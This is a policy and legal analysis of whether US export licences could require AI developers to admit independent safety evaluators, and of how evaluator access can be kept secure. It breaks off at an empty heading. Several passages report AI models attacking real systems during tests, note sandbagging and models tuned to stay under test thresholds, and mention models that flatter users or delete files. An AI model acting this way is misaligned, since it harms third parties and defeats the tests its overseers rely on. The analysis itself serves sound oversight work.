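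Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 January 2026 as the date those duties were to begin. BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule eight months earlier. Miller & Chevalier (2026) report that BIS considered the older regulations still in place, presumably including the original 2024 authorisation. But an operator had little reason to spend heavily on standards that BIS had said it would replace.

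BIS removed the data-centre authorisation in November 2026. Exporters must now ask how a data centre screens its customers, and BIS will presume a prohibited use if the operator refuses to answer, as Holland & Knight explain. This gives operators a strong reason to answer, but the questions now usually come from a supplier who wants the sale. BIS no longer gets an advance promise of entry from each approved data centre, although it can still ask to visit.

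An operator that refused a review under the old scheme risked losing its authorisation. Its suppliers would then have had to apply for ordinary licences, which was inconvenient but not a ban. This limited penalty made the scheme easier for companies to accept, but probably also weaker.

### Government visits to buyers

BIS uses the term *end-use checks* for both its pre-licence checks and its post-shipment verifications. A pre-licence visit might well have exposed New Matrix, but it isn't clear whether BIS made one before Commerce cleared the company.

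After shipment, an officer can compare serial numbers with the export documents and ask how the buyer is using the goods. BIS chooses whom to visit, often because of intelligence or irregularities in the paperwork. Some officers are based at American embassies, and BIS also sends investigators from the United States. The American government pays for the visits, and the officers report to BIS.

The host government can make inspections difficult. In China, BIS arranges its visits through the Ministry of Commerce, whose officials normally attend. This process gives a company that has moved its chips elsewhere some time to prepare an explanation.

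In October 2022, BIS set out what it would do if a government kept preventing a check on a company. Sixty days after requesting the check, BIS would begin adding the company to the *Unverified List*. Suppliers can't use licence exceptions to send goods to a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that don't require a licence. After another 60 days, BIS could start moving the company to the *Entity List*. Suppliers need a licence to send most or all American goods to a company on that list, and are often refused one.

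BIS applied both parts of this policy in December 2022. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had prevented the checks, and took more than twenty Chinese companies off the Unverified List after the Chinese government had let American officers visit them. China had long been reluctant to allow such visits, so the threat of losing American supplies seems to have worked.

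These checks work best with things that stay in one place. An officer in Johor could count the AI servers in an afternoon and find every one in its rack, even if the operator had rented them all to a company in Shenzhen the week before. To discover the rental, the officer would need customer contracts, billing records and probably computer logs, which would make the job closer to an audit.

### Nuclear safeguards

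The United States has required international inspections of its nuclear exports for decades. An American supplier that wants to sell enriched uranium to a Japanese power company, for example, applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports of nuclear fuel and reactors. The commission decides under the Atomic Energy Act, and BIS has no role in the decision.

Section 127 of that Act sets conditions for the particular export. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, must apply *safeguards* to the fuel and to any plutonium the reactor produces from it, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Japan must keep the material physically secure and get American approval before sending it to another country or reprocessing it.

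Section 128 goes much further, allowing the United States to export to a country without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA has safeguards on all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities, including reactors the country built itself or bought from France. A fuel shipment to one power station can therefore depend on inspections at another that has never had any American equipment.

The inspected country first declares how much nuclear material it has and where it is. IAEA inspectors compare this with the operators' records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA selects the inspectors and pays them mainly from its member countries' contributions. The country may reject an individual inspector, but if it repeatedly rejects inspectors, the matter goes to the IAEA's board.

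The inspectors report to the IAEA, so neither the American supplier nor its customer controls the findings. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports this to the UN Security Council. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a country that ends its safeguards or seriously violates them, unless the President grants a waiver.

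The best-known refusal concerned Tarapur, an Indian power station with American-built reactors that the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply with fuel. Congress added section 128 in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device, but India would not accept the inspections of all its nuclear facilities that the section required. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license more fuel exports. President Carter overrode it, and the Senate narrowly voted not to block him. In 1982 the American and Indian governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

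India thus kept the reactors running without agreeing to inspections of everything else. The American law was strict, but India could get fuel from another country and the President had foreign-policy reasons to make an exception. (Congress later allowed the President to exempt India from section 128, as part of a nuclear agreement between the two countries.)

### Auditors after a violation

BIS can also require a company that has broken export rules to accept outside supervision as a condition of settling its case. The strongest example is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had illegally supplied American technology to Iran and North Korea. Its first settlement, in 2017, included an independent monitor. A year later, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and banned the company from receiving American goods. ZTE soon announced that it had stopped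 its main business operations.

To get the ban lifted, ZTE agreed in June 2018 to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. It also had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. Commerce announced that BIS would choose the team, which would answer to BIS and monitor in real time whether ZTE was following American export law. BIS suspended the ban for the same ten years, so the agency could reinstate it if ZTE broke the agreement.

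This gave BIS much more access than an ordinary licence does, because ZTE couldn't survive without American parts and had already admitted to serious violations. A company with a clean record would have little reason to accept similar terms.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who gets in, and when | What they inspect | Who chooses and pays | Who gets the findings | If the company or country refuses |
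|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 test | A US laboratory, before each shipment | Samples of the chips, for performance | The exporter chooses and presumably pays; BIS can disqualify | The exporter, who must send the certificate to BIS | BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence |
| Data-centre authorisation (2024–2026) | US officials, for reviews under the authorisation | The site, its security and its use of the chips | The US government | BIS and other US departments | The data centre risks losing its authorisation |
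| End-use checks | US officials, before the licence or after shipment | The buyer, the location of the goods and their use | The US government | BIS | BIS may reject the application or restrict future supplies |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors, for as long as safeguards apply | Nuclear material, records and facilities | The IAEA, with member countries' money | The IAEA, and the Security Council in serious cases | The United States stops exports, unless the President grants a waiver |
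| ZTE settlement | Compliance coordinators, for ten years after a violation | Compliance with US export law | BIS chooses; ZTE pays | BIS | BIS can reinstate the ban |

### What carries over to AI models

The H200 test is the closest of these arrangements to a pre-release model evaluation, because an outsider examines the product before the customer gets it. Several of its rules would suit model evaluators. A London team that tests a Californian model shouldn't own shares in the developer, and it should choose its own questions, just as the laboratory chooses its own chips. A government could also keep the power to disqualify an evaluator for poor work.

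If BIS applied the rule's American headquarters requirement to evaluators, it would exclude the London team and AISI. The requirement does little harm with chips, because many American laboratories can measure memory bandwidth, but an expert in a particular pathogen or type of cyberattack may be hard to replace.

The nuclear system avoids this problem by using an international body, which also makes inspectors less dependent on the company they inspect. But the system took decades to build, and its inspectors apply an agreed test, which is whether all declared material is still there and in peaceful use. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on how much dangerous help a model may give before it counts as unsafe.

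Another difference is that data-centre reviews, end-use checks and nuclear safeguards mostly apply to the foreign recipient, while a model evaluator usually needs access to the American developer. An evaluator who visited the developer's customer in Toronto would learn how the customer uses the model, but very little about what else the model can do.

The recipient also has to want the goods enough to accept the inspections. India found another source of fuel, and China has been willing to leave its companies short of H200s while it develops its own chips. If American models came with intrusive conditions, some foreign customers would probably choose Chinese models they can download and run themselves.

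None of these inspectors judges whether an AI model is safe, even when the recipient accepts every condition. An H200 chip can pass its laboratory test, arrive at the right building and still run a model that helps its user make a toxin. Nuclear inspections also separate diversion from safety, with IAEA safeguards inspectors looking for diverted material and other IAEA teams reviewing the operating safety of power stations at the host country's invitation.

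Commerce came closer to a safety condition when it ended the restrictions on Anthropic. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* carries a Reuters account of the letter in which Lutnick confirmed that neither Fable nor Mythos needed a licence any longer. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report any malicious activity.

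Unlike the chip and nuclear inspections, these commitments concern a model's behaviour and misuse. Commerce must have made some judgement about Anthropic's safeguards before it lifted the restrictions. But in the passage Reuters quotes, Anthropic is responsible for finding the risks and reporting them to the government, and Lutnick doesn't mention an independent evaluator.

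## Whether a licence can require a company to admit safety evaluators

BIS could probably write a licence that requires an AI developer to let independent evaluators test its model, but only if the developer needs a licence in the first place and the test serves one of the purposes for which Congress allows export controls. Both conditions are hard to meet at the moment. Most closed weights appear to have needed no licence since November, and Congress mainly had weapons, foreign armies and sabotage in mind, while evaluators are also concerned with many other risks.

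A Californian developer might want to send the weights of a new model to a hosting company in Toronto, which would run the model for Canadian businesses. If BIS had put such weights back on its control list, the developer would need a licence.

### What the statute allows

Section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lists ECRA's purposes. BIS may restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that would harm American national security. It may control items for use in weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programmes, and "activities undertaken specifically to cause significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure". It may also use controls to carry out American foreign policy, including protecting human rights. BIS must first consider the effect on the American economy, and may use controls only as far as necessary.

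The last sentence of section 4811 allows BIS to use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" the section lists, which range from preserving military superiority to making licensing predictable. Hardly any control furthers all of them, so a court would probably read the sentence as limiting BIS to the listed objectives. BIS would still have to name one that the evaluation serves.

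Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lets Commerce require licences for exports of controlled items and attach conditions that bind both Americans and foreigners. Commerce can demand the information it needs to run the controls. It can also take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless another law forbids it. BIS cited the whole section, including this last power, when it introduced laboratory tests for H200 chips.

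The catch-all helps BIS exercise powers that ECRA already gives it, such as deciding on licences, and a laboratory report is plainly relevant to those decisions. But the catch-all would be a poor basis for a separate power to inspect AI companies.

Neither ECRA nor Part 750 of the EAR, which governs the issuing of licences, lists what a licence condition may cover. BIS does mention one kind of outside monitor in Part 750. An American company that wants a licence to send its satellite abroad for launch must arrange for the Defense Department to monitor all launch activities, and must get the department's approval of its plan for controlling the transfer of technology.

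Satellite monitoring is a useful precedent for requiring a company to admit outsiders, but the monitors work for the government and are there to stop know-how from leaking. Congress also required this monitoring in a 1998 law, after a controversy over help that American satellite companies had given to Chinese rocket engineers. It has not given BIS a similar instruction about AI evaluators.

### Three ways to write the requirement

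BIS could require a certificate before it fully reviews the application, as it does for the H200. For the Toronto export, the certificate would come from an evaluator instead of a laboratory. The developer could still keep evaluators out, but would probably lose the sale. If it lied about the test in its application, the licence would be void from the day BIS issued it, and any weights already in Toronto would have gone there without a licence.

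BIS could instead approve the export and make testing a condition of the licence. This suits a model that will change, because the condition can require a new test every six months or before each new version. BIS could also extend the condition to Toronto by directing the hosting company to let the evaluator check that the safeguards still work on the company's servers.

The remaining option is a licence exception that requires testing. Any developer could send weights to Canada, for example, without applying to BIS, as long as an independent evaluator had tested the model in the past six months. ECRA lets Commerce create exceptions that further its objectives. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for some exports of closed weights, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe, and BIS could have added a testing requirement to it.

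A licence exception would give every developer the same published terms, which is fairer than negotiating with each company. But BIS would not review the test before the weights left the country unless the terms also required a report.

| Design | The developer, as exporter | The foreign buyer | A data-centre operator abroad | If nobody does the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate before review | Must supply or promise it to get case-by-case review | Not bound, though its help may be necessary | Not bound, unless it is the applicant | BIS will probably refuse the licence |
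| Condition on the licence | Bound, unless BIS directs the condition at someone else | Bound if BIS directs the condition at it | Bound if it holds the licence or BIS directs the condition at it | Someone has violated the EAR |
| Condition on an exception | Bound if it uses the exception | Bound if it uses the exception to reexport | Bound if it uses the exception to reexport or transfer | The exporter has shipped without a licence |

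None of these designs would bind a company that exports nothing, because Section 4813 covers licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If the developer keeps its model in California and uses it only for its own research, it never applies for a licence and BIS has nothing to attach a condition to, even though that model could easily be more dangerous than the one going to Toronto.

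Employing foreign nationals rarely means the developer needs a licence, because it can usually show them EAR99 code and weights without one. BIS can also require licences for some activities by Americans, but running a chatbot for customers in the United States isn't one of them, because it doesn't support a weapons programme or a foreign army or intelligence service.

In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies training the largest models should regularly report the results of their safety tests, whether or not they exported. It relied on a different statute, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The companies would have reported on their own tests and would not have had to admit outsiders. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and BIS never finalised the rule.

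### Using chip licences as a way in

Advanced chips need export licences for many destinations, so BIS could try to regulate models by attaching conditions to those licences. The January rule on sales to China already requires exporters to verify that the data centre and its cloud customers won't give military users, among others, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

Since November, a data-centre operator in Johor may also need its own licence to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS could then require the operator to admit an outsider as a condition of that licence. WilmerHale's doubts about whether ECRA lets BIS regulate such services would apply to that condition too.

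The larger problem is practical, because the operator owns the chips while its customer owns the model and may have encrypted it. To give an evaluator access to the model, BIS would also have to impose a condition on the customer, and a Chinese AI company might prefer to rent elsewhere. An auditor who examined contracts and computer logs would need much less from the customer and would probably tell BIS more about who was using the chips.

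Chip licences are also a poor way to reach the American developers that evaluators most want to test. A condition on Nvidia's sale to a Malaysian company doesn't bind a Californian developer that has no part in the sale. If the developer builds its own data centre in Malaysia, its supplier can use the exclusion for American-owned buyers and needs no licence under that provision. BIS could add a testing duty to the exclusion, but it created the exclusion to reduce the burden on these buyers.

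### A model that can attack infrastructure

Now suppose the model going to Toronto can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and write programs to exploit them. This is plausible, since Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to HSF Kramer.

The argument for a testing condition is that BIS needs to know how capable a model is to decide whether to license its export, and an independent evaluator's test is more reliable than a form filled in by the seller. Capability matters because attacks on critical infrastructure are on ECRA's list, and a model that makes them much easier could also strengthen a foreign army. We assume the weights are a controlled item, and someone might steal them from Toronto. After the export, a second test can show whether the safeguards BIS relied on are still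 in place.

Even here, the developer could object that BIS should test the model itself, or rely on other government experts, before involving a private evaluator. It could also argue that Chinese companies already publish models that are nearly as good. Congress wrote in section 4811 that American controls on widely available items are generally less effective, and section 4813 requires a process for assessing whether a foreign equivalent makes a control pointless. The strength of this second objection depends on the gap between the models, which an evaluator could help measure.

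### A model that is merely unreliable

Suppose a model is bad at hacking but invents legal citations, flatters its users and sometimes deletes files it was supposed to organise. Customers in Toronto have good reason to want an independent test, but it is much harder to explain why an American export office should require one.

BIS could try to rely on three of the listed purposes. It might argue that faulty models damage America's technological leadership, but the same reasoning would let it inspect the brakes of exported cars. Foreign policy is broad enough to cover almost anything, so a court might hesitate to accept it here without something more specific, such as a model sold to help a government persecute people. Infrastructure looks more promising, since an unreliable model could well cause a power cut, but Congress wrote "undertaken specifically", which does not cover accidents.

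Courts have also become wary of agencies that claim broad new powers under existing statutes, although they usually give the government more room on national security. A rule that had BIS judge the general safety of every exported model would invite a challenge on those grounds. Testing whether a model can help someone attack power stations would be much easier to defend.

Some behaviour falls between the two cases. In AISI's test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. If a model breaks into computers while pursuing a harmless task, nobody intended the attack, so the words about infrastructure don't fit well. But the behaviour is also evidence that a dangerous ability is poorly controlled, and BIS could reasonably require a test for unauthorised attacks on that ground. BIS would do better to call it a test of cyber capability than one of "alignment" or "trustworthiness".

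### Where the power runs out

The analysis so far has assumed that BIS controls the weights. If it doesn't, BIS would first have to create a licence requirement, by adding weights to its list again or by sending the developer an is-informed letter. The letter is quicker, but the licence condition would then depend on the letter being valid. If the Canadian businesses query the model on servers in California, BIS would also have to establish that access to a hosted model is an export. Section 4813(b) is another obstacle, because ECRA generally can't be used to control what the emergency-powers statute exempts, and that may include a model's answers as "informational materials".

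A developer might also offer access in exchange for having a licence requirement lifted, much as Anthropic made promises to Commerce in June. But once no licence is needed, such promises are not licence conditions, and breaking them doesn't in itself violate the EAR. Commerce's obvious remedy would be to send another letter.

#### Fees and time

Under section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code, "no fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application, but it is unclear from the wording who is forbidden to charge. BIS evidently thinks a private laboratory can bill for testing, since it refers to the laboratory's fees in its January rule. That reading seems reasonable, because the laboratory is selling a service and BIS gets none of the money.

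The certificate is still the riskiest of the designs, because the developer must commit to paying for a test before BIS will give its application ordinary consideration. A test after BIS has issued the licence is safer. Having a government body do the evaluation and bill the developer would be riskier than any of these designs.

The H200 scheme also involves a 25 per cent tariff, which *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) connects with the required test. Formally, the tariff is a charge on imports, not on licence applications. But BIS requires the test that brings the chips into the country, so a challenger could argue that the tariff is in effect a charge for the licence. Model weights wouldn't raise this problem because they are already in California.

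Congress also said in section 4815 that BIS should try to decide applications within about 30 days. An evaluation of 20 business days takes four weeks by itself. If BIS required the results before deciding, the evaluator would have to hurry or the developer would have to start the evaluation long before applying.

#### The courts

BIS could introduce an evaluator requirement without asking for public comments, because Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts its work under ECRA from the usual rulemaking procedures and from ordinary judicial review. A developer would still get a formal hearing before BIS could impose a civil penalty. It could also argue in court that BIS had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority under ECRA, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that claims of the second kind rarely succeed.

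An appendix published by the National Academies criticised similar restrictions on judicial review in the earlier export statute and argued that courts could review non-political questions without endangering national security. Weak review is also a problem for evaluators, who probably can't sue to enforce the licence if the developer shuts them out halfway through a test. They would have to persuade BIS to act, and BIS might have diplomatic or commercial reasons not to.

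#### Trade secrets

Testing a model properly can reveal how it works, so a developer required to admit evaluators might argue that the government was taking its trade secrets without compensation. The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about safety data that pesticide makers had to submit to sell their products. Monsanto mostly lost where it had submitted the data knowing how the government might use it.

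That helps BIS, because a developer would read the condition before accepting the licence. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. The developer would argue that selling software is like selling raisins. BIS would answer that courts have never recognised a general right to export. BIS seems likely to win if the evaluator only uses the model under a confidentiality agreement, and less likely to win if the developer must hand over the weights.

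#### Other countries' laws

Canada might object if BIS ordered a hosting company in Toronto to open its servers to an American evaluator. The company might also have promised its customers that no outsider would see their data. Access would be harder in China, where organisations need official approval to give foreign law-enforcement bodies data stored there. BIS can make foreign cooperation a term of the sale, but that doesn't excuse a foreign company from its own country's law, and BIS officers have no right to enter its premises without the host government's consent.

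These problems mostly disappear if the evaluator does as much of the evaluation as possible in California before the export. A foreign site visit could then be short and cover only what has changed, such as the filters, the login system and the logs.

### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the government's review of new models. Developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

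Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing a source, that Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pushed for this language. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, reportedly kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

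The disclaimer doesn't protect a developer from an evaluator condition, because it is about section 3 of the order and BIS would rely on ECRA. Section 5 leaves the legal powers of government departments unchanged and says that the order creates no enforceable rights. So BIS can require a licence for an export even though the order itself creates no licensing system.

BIS would have more trouble with the politics. If it required every developer to pass an outside test before exporting, it would create much of what the White House said it wasn't creating. HSF Kramer also doubts that the review is really voluntary when the government can impose export controls on a company at the last minute. A developer may cooperate just to avoid those controls.

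The order wouldn't help most independent evaluators even if every developer took part. As RUSI point out, government access is different from access for outside evaluators whose purpose is assurance. The order provides for government access and lets officials help choose trusted partners. It doesn't require any of those partners to be evaluators, or allow them to publish what they find.

### A sample condition

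It is hard to know from outside whether BIS has ever required a safety evaluator in a licence, because ECRA makes licences and applications confidential. A condition for the Toronto export might read:

> Before exporting the Model, the licensee shall give a qualified independent evaluator sufficient access to test whether the Model could materially help a user disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether the safeguards described in the application prevent this. The ultimate consignee shall permit the evaluator to repeat the safeguard tests on the Model as installed. The licensee shall arrange new tests before exporting any significantly more capable version. The evaluator shall report its findings to BIS and keep the licensee's information confidential.

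There is no sentence forbidding military use because the EAR already address it. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* explain that BIS generally stopped using such conditions in December 2014 because they repeated the regulations.

Several words in the draft could cause trouble:

- "Qualified independent" leaves open who decides. BIS could borrow the January rule's requirements for laboratories. Without something similar, the developer could choose a friendly evaluator and BIS could reject a critical one.
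- "Sufficient access" is the worst phrase in the draft. RUSI note that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and evaluators and developers still disagree about what that means. A company facing penalties needs to know whether it must provide, say, a version without safeguards for 20 business days.
- "Materially help" needs a comparison. Almost any chatbot can help a burglar to write a polite email. The condition should ask how much more a user could do with the model than with tools that are already available.
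- "Disrupt critical infrastructure" is the safest part, because it comes close to ECRA's own words. If BIS replaced it with "behave unsafely", evaluators could test for more, but the condition would lose its clearest legal basis.
- "The ultimate consignee shall permit" means that the Toronto company must obey an American agency on Canadian soil. BIS should at least get its written acknowledgement before the weights leave.
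- "Significantly more capable" invites an argument over every update. A score on a named test would be clearer, though a developer might then train its model to stay just below it.
- "The evaluator shall" may not bind the evaluator at all. Part 750 allows BIS to direct conditions at another party to the transaction, and someone who tests the model is arguably not a party to its sale. BIS should require the developer to put these duties in its contract with the evaluator.

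The draft also has two gaps. It requires a test but doesn't say what happens if the model does badly. BIS could suspend the licence without notice, but the developer would reasonably want to know beforehand what result would stop the export. If the evaluator is foreign, the tests may also involve controlled technology, so the developer should name the evaluator in its application and ask for permission to share what the tests require.

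### Whether another route would be better

An export licence is poorly suited to requiring safety tests. If a model helps people to attack power stations, they can use it to do so within the United States, where a licence to export it to Canada has no effect. The test would also come late, after the developer has finished the model, found a customer and probably announced a date. If the aim is to find out whether frontier models are dangerous, it makes more sense to tie the tests to developing or releasing a model than to exporting it.

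Tying tests to licences could even reduce the access evaluators have now. If any finding could lose it an export licence, a developer that now invites outsiders to look for problems might become as wary of them as developers already are of the EU's AI Office.

The strongest argument for using export controls is that BIS already has the power, backed by criminal penalties, while many of the alternatives are proposals or promises.

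#### Laws and bills

States can regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by disclosing that they used none.

SB 813, another Californian bill, would have gone further in the form its sponsor proposed in 2025. The state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would get some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that wanted the protection would have to satisfy the certifying organisation, which could insist on examining the model.

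AB 1405, from the same year, would make auditors register with the state before doing audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. This might make audits more trustworthy, but the bill wouldn't oblige developers to be audited.

The value of Illinois SB 315 to evaluators depends on whether its final text entitles an outsider to test a company's models or only to read its records.

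State AI laws are vulnerable to federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them.

Congress could avoid that problem. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. Officials could ask for code, training data and weights, and a developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would compel testing much more directly than an export licence, but it would give access to a government programme and not necessarily to independent evaluators.

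#### The White House accord and the company pledges

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor of internal controls may also have no reason to examine the model itself. The auditor could confirm that the developer follows its own testing procedure without finding out whether the procedure detects problems.

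Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised access closer to what evaluators want. Earlier in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, meaning outsiders who work within the company. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months instead of testing it for a few days, and could see models that the company never exports or releases. But the company decides whom to admit and what to show them, and it can change its mind.

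| Route | Who it covers | Is access compulsory? | What an evaluator may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence condition | Exporters that need a licence, and other parties BIS names | Yes, while the condition applies | Whatever BIS specifies |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Developers that seek certification | No, but certified developers get legal protection | Whatever the certifying organisation requires |
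| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | Auditors | No | Depends on the law that requires the audit |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of the most powerful systems | Yes, for a government programme | Potentially code, training data and weights |
| White House accord | Six companies | No | Probably controls and records |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Whatever each company agrees to show |

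A law requiring independent testing of frontier models before release would work better than any export condition. It would cover models that are never exported, and Congress or a state could say openly that the purpose was safety. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already provides part of this.

Until American law provides something similar, a licence condition makes sense for a small class of exports, those that send controlled weights with serious cyber abilities to a host whose safeguards BIS can't check from Washington. If embedded evaluators had already examined the model, BIS could avoid making the developer pay for a second set of tests by accepting their report as the certificate, as long as the developer couldn't choose which findings went into it.

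## Security conditions for evaluator access

The parties to a licence or an ordinary contract have to weigh what an evaluator might find against what it might leak when they decide how much access is "sufficient". Testing can also cause harm directly. In 2026, models under evaluation broke into the systems of real organisations unconnected to the tests.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

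- *AL1* lets evaluators question the model before release and read its answers. They can also read its *chain of thought* (the working it writes out before answering), try a version without refusal training, and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The company tells them which dangerous subjects were in the training data, how its filters work, and whether its own tests gave conflicting results.
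- *AL2* adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, next-word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses to each request. The company also describes its own testing methods in detail.
- *AL3* adds the model's activations and its *gradients*, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the output. Evaluators can retrain the model towards a goal they define. The company gives them its full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

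Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

AL1 lets the London team look for dangerous abilities and try to trick the model, but the team will probably find only the obvious problems. AL2 lets it retrain the model to bring out abilities that refusals hide. AL3 lets it alter the model's internal state and look for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a big jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result.

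Some simple probability shows the limits of asking questions. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 runs, a team that does 5,000 runs has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing it. The team would need nearly 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Behaviour this rare can still be serious. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, reports that the accidents described below happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations.

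The EU's code of practice accepts three standards of "appropriate" access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though this is their own interpretation and rests partly on inference. For example, for monitoring after release, the code requires companies to give outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They reason that evaluators should get the same version before release, because the risks and costs are similar. They also warn that following best practice doesn't necessarily satisfy the code.

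Companies don't always provide even the lowest level of access, and they often allow far less than 20 days. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with AL3's full access to internals. The evidence for the benefits of full access comes from models that anyone can download.

### Questions and answers

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, but mostly leave companies to decide which ones suit each access level. Even AL1, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers, needs strict control over who takes part. It includes a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which would be more useful to a criminal than most trade secrets.

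The evaluator should give the developer the name of everyone who will use the model. Each person should have an account that expires automatically and gives access only to their part of the work, so that a biologist can't open the cybersecurity transcripts. Vetting should check for ties to competitors, because someone who tests models for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

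A developer may need to know the nationalities of an evaluator's team before showing them controlled technology, even though nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will leak information. Screening by nationality can weaken the evaluator's independence, since a developer that decides whom to clear could exclude a tester who criticizes it and blame export law. An American evaluator can't easily avoid this problem by hiring only Americans, because US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship in hiring.

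It would be better for the evaluator to choose its own team and for the developer to screen people only for access to material that needs a licence. If the developer rejects someone, it should give a reason that an outsider can review. These measures would not help if BIS sent another letter like the one in June.

The parties can write these arrangements into a *technology control plan*, a document that American universities and defence contractors use when foreign colleagues work near controlled technology. For the London team, the plan would list the controlled material, who may see it and where. It might let the biologist read test scores and most transcripts, but require a cleared reviewer to check any new method for producing a toxin first. It should name the person in charge and explain what to do if someone opens a file they aren't allowed to see.

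The developer will want to log every query, along with who sent it and when. A log helps to trace a leak, and it may reveal a tester who asks for more help with an attack than the test requires. But it also lets the developer see the evaluator's questions and possibly train its next model to do well on them, which would make the test much less useful.

One solution is for a separate security team or an outside custodian to keep the readable log and open it only when an automatic alarm or a specific suspicion justifies it. The people who train the model would not see the log. This costs money, but an evaluator that wants to reuse its tests has good reason to insist on this arrangement.

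### Probabilities and retraining

Someone who can see a model's next-word probabilities can work out part of its design with fairly simple mathematics. At each step, the model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. If the list has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 words, every set of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 8,000 patterns. Someone who collects the full scores for slightly more than 8,000 prompts can work out how many patterns there are, and therefore the length of the internal list, which is the model's width.

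A model's width reveals far less than its weights, but a competitor would still like to know it. The developer can reduce this leak by limiting how many scores it returns. An evaluator measuring the probability of a particular dangerous answer needs only the scores for the words in that answer.

When an evaluator fine-tunes a model, the result may be more dangerous than the original. The fine-tuned copy should stay on the developer's servers, where only the people running the test can use it, and the developer should delete it when both sides have finished with the results. Filtering the evaluator's training data makes the copy safer but may defeat the purpose of the test, which is to find out what a determined user could achieve.

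Testers with AL2 access also learn which requests get past the filters. The developer and the evaluator should each share those examples only with a small group until the developer has fixed the weaknesses.

Access at this depth has some precedent. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, details of the design and lists of known weaknesses. Anthropic concludes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that such partnerships work best "when technical teams work closely together". But both institutes are government bodies, and a small charity might have trouble getting the same terms.

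### Looking inside the model

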